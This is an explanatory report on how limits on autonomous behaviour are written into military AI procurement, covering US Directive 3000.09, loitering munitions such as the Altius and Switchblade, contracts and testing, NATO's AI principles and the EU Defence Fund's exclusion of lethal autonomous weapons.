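# Writing and verifying capability ceilings in military AI procurement

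## What is a capability ceiling, and where in a weapons purchase can it be written?

A capability ceiling is a written limit on what a military system is able or allowed to do without a person. It may specify which targets a weapon can engage, where and when it can engage them, or when it must stop and wait for a human decision. Armed forces write such limits into policy directives, technical requirements, contracts, test plans, legal reviews and orders in the field. Most of these documents are part of procurement, the process in which a military decides what it needs, finds a supplier, signs a contract, and tests and accepts what arrives.

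One example is the Altius-700M, a loitering munition made by the US company Anduril. It is a drone that circles an area until a target turns up, then flies into the target and explodes. According to TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), it carries a 33-pound warhead and can stay in the air for up to 75 minutes. Anduril told TWZ that a human operator keeps "custody of key decisions", including the order to strike once the software has found a target. After that order, the drone's onboard software finishes the attack. In a 2023 demonstration, one soldier ran two of the smaller Altius-600s, one with sensors and one with a warhead. The drones searched for signals, the soldier marked a surface-to-air missile site as hostile and authorised the strike, and the software then automatically sent the sensor drone to inspect the damage.

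The soldier's approval in the middle of that sequence seems to be a choice, not a technical necessity. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius as able to carry out the whole mission by itself. It cites a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive as the source for the rule that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

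The drone's technical capability depends on its sensors, software and warhead. It is authorised to do less, because somebody decided that it must wait for an operator's command. A capability ceiling can limit either the capability or the authorisation. If the software withholds the arming signal until the operator sends a command, engineers can test the ceiling by trying to break that lock. If the rule exists only in a manual, a single order could permit the drone's full capability. *Just Security* attributes the Altius limit to both system design and operating procedure, but the public evidence, which comes mostly from the manufacturer, does not show how much each contributes.

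Unlike a capability ceiling, a use restriction limits what the buyer may do with a system, whatever the system can do. The best-known recent case involves Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", and it took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. The dispute was about what the Pentagon was allowed to do with a model it already had.

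Users also hold the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US firm AeroVironment, below its technical capability, though by a smaller margin. *Just Security* reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators still mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only in the final dive. *Up Close*, an Inside Unmanned Systems interview with AeroVironment's chief executive, puts the number of deployed Switchblade 600s at 6,000. The Switchblade's unused capability was for chasing a target that a person had already picked, while the Altius's extends to finding targets, a much bigger step under US policy.

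### The weapon categories in US policy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the part a person plays in choosing the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies.

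Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised. They pick and engage targets themselves, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A typical example is a ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, gives the example of "fire and forget" weapons such as certain guided missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has identified. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a given model.

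Because that last definition includes the word "intended," a drone whose software could choose its own targets still counts as semi-autonomous if the military intends it to strike only what an operator has picked. The directive also counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures provide assurance that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same Altius could therefore fall into any of the categories, depending on how its owner sets it up and intends to use it. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard this is to judge from outside. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that a human operator performs its strikes.

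US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no fixed definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out during the Anthropic dispute that this standard does not mean a person must approve each strike.

These definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No updated text was publicly known by early December 2026.

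### Why a general-purpose model is a different object

A ceiling on a munition can refer to its warhead, range and list of targets, but a general-purpose AI model has none of these. The same model might summarise maintenance records and help an analyst rank targets, and its developer may know little about either task. A requirement such as "shall engage only armoured vehicles within this area" therefore cannot apply until somebody builds the model into a larger system.

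The form of the sale also differs. Under "AI as a service", the supplier provides the capability and continuing updates, usually through a cloud platform. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) observe in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that traditional procurement instead assumes a fixed, finished product that meets requirements set in advance. A military can store a missile and test it again next year, but the version of a hosted model it tested last month may no longer be running.

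A supplier that still operates the product can also change it or switch it off. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum requires departments to make sure that no one, commercial or otherwise, can without prior approval disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. Weapons with updatable software raise the same worry, but it is greatest for a model that runs on the supplier's own computers.

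Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a chatbot or planning assistant falls outside it even when its output influences a strike. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this exclusion in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the directive's test is functional, based on who selects and engages targets, and that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and commands drones can do both. They would count any such agent as an autonomous weapon, whether or not it has a physical body. The argument is strong for software that issues the strike order but weaker for a model that only drafts options for a commander, who still selects the target. Their proposal to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" might still include such a model.

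### From requirement to rules of engagement

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. Goussac and Boulanin, who work there, divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, evaluating and negotiating, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. Practice varies between countries, and the most public detail is available on the US process.

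Suppose an army wants a drone like the Altius and wants a person to approve every strike. This condition first appears in the requirement, the statement of what the force needs, probably as a single broad sentence. The specification has to turn that sentence into something an engineer can build. It might require the fuze to stay unarmed until the drone receives an authenticated command for that particular target, and it must also define what happens if the radio link fails while the drone is waiting. Goussac and Boulanin stress that requirements should be explicit, testable and contractable before the military issues the solicitation, its formal invitation to suppliers. Adding a limit later means paying for a redesign.

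The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. It is the first document in the process that binds the supplier. It is also the natural place for a use restriction because the buyer makes promises in it too, whereas a requirement or specification describes the product and does not bind the army that wrote it.

After the contract is signed, testers check whether the system stays within the limit. The test plan sets the conditions of each trial, and therefore which parts of the limit are checked. If no trial involves a jammed radio link, the rule for lost links goes into service untested. The next step is acceptance, when the government takes delivery and confirms that the goods match the contract. Acceptance adds no new limit, but an official can in effect remove one by accepting a system that doesn't meet it.

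The directive calls for a legal review of any intended purchase or modification. A reviewer may find a weapon lawful only under certain conditions, and those conditions become another ceiling. The weapon then needs approval for fielding, meaning release for operational use. Some autonomous weapons need a review by top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not. The army's approval rule therefore also determines who has to approve the drone. With the rule in place, the drone goes through ordinary acquisition channels, provided that officials document how they intend to use it.

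Rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom forces may use a weapon, come last. A commander can tighten them overnight, but loosening them is harder because, under the directive, commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval. They also may not modify a semi-autonomous drone to act autonomously unless the change falls within the directive's exemptions or receives specific approval.

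The table shows who controls each document in the US system. The entries on requirements, testing, law and fielding follow the duties the Department of Defense assigns in the directive, and the others reflect ordinary contracting practice.

| Document | Limit it can hold | Who signs or approves | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The human role, types of target, area and duration | The military service, with an assessment by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The service |
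| Specification and solicitation | Measurable thresholds and behaviour on failure | The programme office and its contracting officer | The same officials, freely until award |
| Contract | The supplier's duties to deliver and prove; use restrictions on the buyer | The contracting officer and the supplier | Both together; the government alone where the terms allow |
| Test plan | The conditions under which testers check the limit | The programme; for major programmes, also the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The same offices |
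| Acceptance | None of its own; confirms the contract's limits | An authorised government representative | The contracting officer, by waiving a shortfall |
| Legal review | Conditions for lawful use | The service's lawyers, with the Pentagon's General Counsel where senior review applies | The lawyers, in a new review |
| Fielding approval | Missions, environments and target sets | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, where senior review applies | The same officials; the Deputy Secretary can waive the review |
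| Rules of engagement | Time, place and target in a given operation | The military command | The command, within the approval |

The contract is the only one of these documents that the supplier signs. Most of the others can change without the supplier's consent, and often without its knowledge. A supplier that wants to limit how its product behaves in the field therefore has to get those limits into the contract or build them into the product.

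The sequence is also less orderly in practice. Goussac and Boulanin note that for software, the phases often overlap and repeat, and a supplier may be delivering one version while testers work on another. The offices in the table change too. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the top of the department.

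### Two ways to sign a contract

Most US defence purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has standard clauses on how the government may order changes, inspect goods and end the contract. An other transaction agreement is a contract outside those rules. Congress created these agreements mainly for research, prototypes and follow-on production, and they appeal to technology companies that find the standard rules slow. The parties negotiate most of the terms, so a right to see test data or to approve a model update may exist only if they included it in the agreement.

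The directive's testing duties apply to a weapon whichever acquisition pathway is used, and its definition of fielding covers prototypes that go into operational use. Use restrictions have no such backing. The June memorandum orders the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the US law firm Crowell & Moring. Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract even when the supplier has done nothing wrong.

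### Testing, certifying and enforcing a limit

Whether a written limit restrains anything depends on whether it can be tested, certified and enforced. Testing requires a trial that can be run before fielding and whose result would show that the system had crossed the line. For the army's drone, testers could withhold the operator's approval over many runs, jam the link in some of them, and count how often the fuze arms anyway. Certification requires a responsible authority that can sign a statement that one particular version of the system meets the limit, and can say when that statement lapses. Enforcement requires somebody who can notice a breach and has the power to stop it or obtain a remedy.

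A limit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The drone's arming rule could work in every trial and still fail later if a unit in the field installs new software and nobody outside the unit finds out. A promise not to use a model for domestic surveillance cannot be tested in advance, because no trial of the model can show what an agency will do with it next year. Enforcing that promise depends entirely on whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it.

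## What does US Directive 3000.09 require, and what does it leave open?

The first version of Directive 3000.09 dates from November 21, 2012. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) calls it one of the first initiatives of its kind. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current public text on January 25, 2023. The directive binds the department's offices and commands, not its suppliers.

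The 2023 rewrite made the directive longer but did not change policy much. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it to reporters, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Breaking Defense also reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the change was not radical, and considered the result an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of the "human operator" in the 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, but the meaning is the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

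The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, from a weapon's design to its use in combat. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator guides manually. An anti-tank mine therefore needs no approval under the directive, even though it explodes without anyone deciding to attack that particular tank. An official told DefenseScoop (2023) that the cyber exclusion probably dated back to the 2012 version.

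### What the design must allow

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, but it leaves open when they exercise it. A commander who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target, then launches a drone that selects and attacks the targets itself, has exercised some judgment, and whether it is enough depends on the case. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. That is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence at sea and drones over a city, but it doesn't give engineers a standard they can build to or test.

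The directive's limits on time and place are more concrete. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive sets no maximum area or duration, because these depend on the commander's intentions for each use.

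A drone could meet this requirement with an adjustable boundary and a timer. Suppose a commander gives it 40 minutes inside an area five kilometres wide, and the time runs out before it can strike. It may request an extension if its radio works, but has to end the engagement if the enemy is jamming the radio. Testers can check both outcomes. The directive does not specify what the drone does after ending the engagement, so the specification has to state whether it flies home, lands or destroys itself.

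The weapon also needs protection against tampering and hacking, in keeping with the harm that an intruder or an unintended engagement could cause. An unintended engagement is force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A programme need not reach the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages anything, so a weapon with a known error rate can comply. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable rate. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which would have to appear in other documents.

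Trained operators need controls they can readily understand. The interface should show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote in a letter to the Pentagon that the directive ensures autonomous weapons "allow for termination" (Gallego (2026)). This is clearly true of operator-supervised weapons. For other autonomous weapons, the directive requires deactivation procedures but not a continuous radio link, so an operator may be unable to recall a drone that has flown out of contact.

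If a weapon contains AI, its design and use must also follow five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two come close to a capability ceiling. "Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

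### Which weapons need a senior review

All of these duties apply to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons alike. The senior review applies to fewer. Suppose the army that wanted a person to approve every strike drops that rule, and now wants its drone to hunt tanks by itself. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs top-level approval twice, unless one of four exemptions covers its intended use:

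- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles, as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
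- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which would include some kinds of electronic jamming.

The drone fits none of these exemptions because it attacks. Neither does an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, even if it only guards a base. Exempt weapons skip only the review by senior officials. They still have to meet the design requirements and go through testing and legal review.

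The programme makes the initial decision about whether an exemption applies. It must document that decision before formal development and again before fielding, and it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice. The group includes the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. It advises on a weapon's status when a service or agency asks, but the directive does not require it to look for misclassified programmes. A service that interprets "semi-autonomous" broadly may therefore never come before the senior officials.

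### What the reviewers must find

Formal development starts at Milestone B, when a major programme moves into full engineering work, or after a preliminary design review for smaller programmes. Research and experiments before that point need no senior approval. The army sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, and all three reviewing officials must approve it. The army can then develop the drone, but it needs a second approval before putting it into operational use. If the army buys a finished commercial drone and does no development itself, it would seem to need only the second approval, since the directive calls for both when the department develops a weapon and then fields it.

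The table sets out what the officials must verify each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow it, and allow lawful use |
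| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or ends them or seeks operator input | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the chance and consequences of failure | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
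| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate and the controls are clear |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Reviewers work from designs and plans before development, and mostly from results before fielding. The two entries that bear most directly on a capability ceiling, one on time and area and the other on risk to non-targets, appear only in the list for development. The general testing duty still covers time and area, and the officials who approve fielding see evidence on performance and reliability, but they do not have to find specifically that the finished drone stayed inside its boundary. An army that cares about the boundary should ask for that result itself, since approval does not guarantee that anyone looked at it separately.

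An approval covers the system that the officials reviewed. A later version falls outside that approval, and needs both reviews again, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different. The directive does not define "substantially", and the programme that made the change will usually be the first to judge how large it is.

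In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver, or require the review to be held later. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision on giving notice of such waivers.

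The waiver covers only the approvals and the findings in the table. The design duties, the testing requirements and the service's own legal review are set out elsewhere in the directive and remain in force. However, for a weapon granted a waiver, the three officials would not check that the programme had met them.

### Testing and retesting

The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs a senior review. Each must undergo hardware and software verification and validation, then realistic trials, first during development and later under operational conditions. The trials should include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions that nobody designed into the system but that arise from how its parts interact.

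The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in the results and leaves other officials to decide how much is sufficient. It has no specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026, but it does require trials to confirm that any AI in a weapon is robust. It also assigns the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to issue guidance on how to test that AI. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For AI, the same phrase refers to requirements that put the ethical principles into effect, and those requirements are much harder to express as pass or fail.

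After a weapon finishes its initial operational testing, further changes to it must undergo suitable testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive describes this in terms of operating states, which for a drone might be searching, tracking, waiting for approval and armed. A table called the state transition matrix shows which moves between these states are possible. If an update let the drone move directly from tracking to armed, without waiting for approval, testers would need to identify that change, and the whole weapon might need a new operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much of this work is necessary.

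This works well for software with clearly separated states. How it applies to a retrained image recogniser is less clear, because the recogniser can start mistaking tractors for tanks while every state and transition remains the same. A drone using it could then attack the wrong vehicle even though all its safety features still worked. A programme also has to monitor changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing, and such a case would probably fall under that rule.

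The directive also requires tests to confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. This helps the military correct faults and respond to new countermeasures, but it also makes it easier to depart from the version that testers examined. More frequent reprogramming creates more work for the test offices, whose capacity may be shrinking. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational test director's budget by two-thirds.

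### No ban, and no human in the loop

The directive bans no class of weapon, as Horowitz confirmed to reporters in January 2023, so officials could approve a drone that hunts people on its own if they made the findings in the table. They could also refuse, and the flowchart's instruction not to develop or field the system would then apply.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. Its procedure for approving autonomous weapons would make little sense if a person had to approve every strike.

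Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have been describing current practice, but the department can change that practice without violating the directive. Suppliers, allies and legislators therefore cannot rely on the directive to keep a person in each strike decision.

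### A tank formation that scatters

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, so whether a weapon needs it can depend on what counts as a target that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a hard case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. When the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones can then search for the tanks one by one.

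At launch, the swarm is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a particular formation. Whether it stays semi-autonomous depends largely on whether anyone kept track of the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone followed each vehicle to its hiding place, the swarm can still attack exactly the tanks the operator chose. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons allows software to track selected targets, rank them and time the shots.

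If the swarm has lost track of the original formation, its software must decide whether a tank under some trees belonged to it. The software can probably recognise the model of tank, but a model is not a specific target group. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. On the plainest reading, the drones are now selecting targets, so the swarm is operating as an autonomous weapon.

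The brigade could point to the rule for missiles that lock on after launch and argue that no other tanks are likely to be in view when the drones start to search. That argument gets weaker with every minute after the sighting. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if the formation broke up immediately, its tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area and makes the swarm more likely to find somebody else's vehicles.

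Because intended use decides the category, the brigade could also reply that it meant to strike only one formation. But its planners know that tanks expecting an attack often disperse. If they want the swarm to search for scattered tanks, they intend it to operate autonomously, and the programme should have obtained senior approval for that. None of the exemptions covers an attack on tanks in the field.

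The limits on time and area do not solve the problem either, because a swarm can stay inside its boundary and still hit a tank from a different unit. That tank may well be a lawful target, but no operator selected it, and the same error could lead the swarm to a friendly vehicle. On the most cautious reading, a swarm that loses track of the formation must return to an operator for a new selection, and must abort if it cannot reach one. The directive does not state this, and Just Security urges the Pentagon to clarify the definition for such cases. Just Security also considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on the scattered tanks. Without waiting for the Pentagon, a buyer could specify in the swarm's requirements how old a sighting may be before an operator has to select the target again.

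### How often officials have used the review

No official count of senior reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers was publicly known by early December 2026. The directive does not require the department to publish one, so the evidence is indirect. In November 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme might bring such decisions forward, which suggests that important ones were still to come. In mid-2026, Just Security knew of no report that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it found no direct statement from the department that none had been deployed.

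The directive only describes how officials would authorise such deployments, so Just Security goes too far in reading it to mean that the military does not currently authorise them. The lack of known cases could mean that programmes avoid the review by keeping a person in the decision, that officials have turned weapons down, or that approvals are secret, and the public evidence does not show which. Just Security also says that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually become fully autonomous. It would then need approval before formal development, but outsiders have no reliable way to learn whether officials have given it.

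### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed on September 3. An opinion piece from that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, argued that building human control into the weapons would achieve more than new definitions. In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it, since the White House ordered it to "issue" an update and did not mention publication. The White House also promised a classified annex within the same 90 days. Outsiders cannot enforce the deadline in court because the memorandum creates no rights against the government.

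The order gives little indication of what should change. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. This is in line with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while keeping AI reliable and controllable. In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which does not require a person to approve each strike.

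Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to warn against a rushed revision. Gallego argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would restrict US access to its bases or airspace. The letter requested answers by June 26, and Gallego had received none when NOTUS spoke to the senator about a week after sending it. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text and has since left the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys and that the current version was adaptable enough for new technology. Nobody outside the government has seen the revision, so both views are predictions. Horowitz did think Congress could help protect human judgment by law, and a Senate committee's draft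 defence bill would write the existing review into law.

The yearly reviews that the memorandum also ordered may matter more to suppliers than any single revision. Weapons usually take several years to develop, so a programme could start under one definition of "semi-autonomous" and field its weapon under another. Neither the 2023 text nor the memorandum has a rule for weapons in development when the directive changes.

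The organisations that buy these weapons are also changing. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" over drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. The memo's near-term milestones include new career fields, talks with Congress about acquisition powers and the nomination of a commander by January 7, but not a revised directive. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to test weapons and submit them for senior review. It does not list the new command, so if the command starts buying its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to decide who submits them.

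## What limits do NATO and European rules place on what is bought?

NATO has no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its members buy most of their weapons separately, under national rules, but they share six principles for the responsible use of AI. NATO published the principles in its 2021 AI strategy and applies them to every type of military AI, from sorting spare parts to guiding weapons. The table shows what members commit to under each principle. The last column gives examples of matching contract duties, which are not part of NATO's text.

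| Principle | What members commit to | What a contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable | Data on effects and error rates for the buyer's lawyers |
| Responsibility and accountability | Apply appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | A log linking each strike to the person who authorised it |
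| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review and validation | Records of training data, software versions and test results |
| Reliability | Give AI explicit, well-defined uses and test it within them throughout its life | A list of approved targets and conditions, with a maximum error rate |
| Governability | Keep AI to its intended functions, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or deactivate it | A shutdown that works within a set time |
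| Bias mitigation | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data | A limit on how far error rates may differ between groups of people |

Lawfulness is the hardest principle to turn into a supplier's duty because it depends so much on how a commander uses the system. A supplier can provide evidence for a legal review, but it can't promise that every attack will be lawful. Reliability and governability, which closely resemble two of the Pentagon's AI principles, are easier. Once someone sets numerical thresholds for them, a trial can show that a system has failed to meet them.

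### Turning governability into a requirement

Suppose a European army is buying a drone that must wait for a person to approve every strike. If the army only copies the governability principle into the contract, the supplier has little guidance on what to build, and the two sides could argue for years about whether a behaviour was "unintended".

The army therefore has to start by listing the intended functions. These might be searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking an approved target, all inside an area the commander sets. A machine can then recognise leaving the area or arming without approval as a fault. The contract could require an interlock, separate from the AI model, that checks the drone's position and arming state several times a second. If the interlock detected a fault, it would have to disarm the fuze within, say, two seconds, even with no radio link, since an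 operator's shutdown command might never arrive. In the acceptance trials, testers would cause such faults on purpose and reject the drone if the fuze stayed armed past the time limit.

NATO specifies none of these details, so one army could allow two seconds and another two minutes, and both could claim to follow the principle.

The interlock also detects only the faults someone has listed, so it would not catch an image recogniser mistaking tractors for tanks. Guarding against that mistake requires either an operator with a clear image and enough time to examine it, or a strict limit on the error rate under the reliability principle.

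Deactivating a general-purpose model that helps staff plan operations means cutting off its users or going back to an older version, and detecting a problem depends largely on people checking its output. The contract also needs to settle who may switch the model off, which NATO's principle does not specify. A shutdown function protects the army that controls it, but it becomes a vulnerability if a foreign supplier or government can use it too. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster about Britain's reliance on US technology.

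### The planned certification standard

NATO meant to make the principles more concrete through its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which it set up in October 2022. Each member names one person to the board, from government, universities, companies or civil society. According to the board's founding text, one of its main products was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. In February 2023, NATO (2023) announced that the board had started work on the standard and was due to finish it by the end of that year.

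The deadline passed without a published standard, and no finished one was publicly known by early December 2026. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still listed "standards, assessment templates, review processes" among the results it hoped for, and said it needed a better understanding of who could test and certify AI. The UK Ministry of Defence described the standard as under development in November 2024. So did McDermid, in an undated commentary that refers to the 2026 intake of NATO's start-up accelerator.

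Even a finished standard might not certify a capability ceiling. The founding text calls for a "process standard", which would cover how an organisation develops and manages AI. A company could follow the whole process and still deliver a drone that sometimes leaves its area. To certify the ceiling, an authority would have to examine test results for a specific version of the drone.

### What force the principles have

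NATO's AI strategy is a political commitment by the member states. Its principles are a "baseline for Allies" and do not override existing national or international obligations. The strategy contains no penalty for a member that ignores the principles, and members may choose whether to use the review board's tools. NATO's plan for autonomous systems adds no ban of its own on lethal autonomous weapons, because it refers instead to the guiding principles that states endorsed under the UN convention on conventional weapons.

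The board has more influence over NATO's own staff and agencies. The leaders of their AI projects must periodically assess their own compliance with the principles, and would have to follow the certification standard once it existed. However, the two strategies and the board's founding text don't require purchase contracts to cite the principles. Whether NATO's own AI purchases of 2025 and 2026 bind suppliers to the principles therefore depends on the wording of each contract. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups, appends the principles to its *Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026), but that policy doesn't restrict what armies buy.

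### The European Defence Fund's exclusion

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) has more force because funding depends on compliance. It created the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion for military research and development from 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) bars the Fund from supporting products that international law prohibits and the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike people "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over how they select and engage targets. The Fund may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

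All 27 member states voted for the regulation, though Turek (2024) notes in *The European Defence Fund* that some had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek also traces how the clause became narrower. The European Commission's first proposal mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in its introductory text. The European Parliament then added a clause excluding those without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets, human or not. The final version inserted "the possibility for" before "meaningful human control" and limited the exclusion to strikes against humans.

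Both additions could matter a great deal. Suppose a drone has one mode in which an operator picks each target and another in which the software does. It arguably offers the possibility of human control, so it might qualify for EU money even if its owner later leaves it in the second mode. But in the United States, an intended autonomous mode would trigger the senior review unless an exemption applied.

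An autonomous weapon that attacks only unoccupied radars also seems to fall outside the exclusion. A weapon that attacks tanks is harder to classify because tanks have crews, and the regulation does not specify when an attack on an object counts as a strike against humans. It also does not define "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control".

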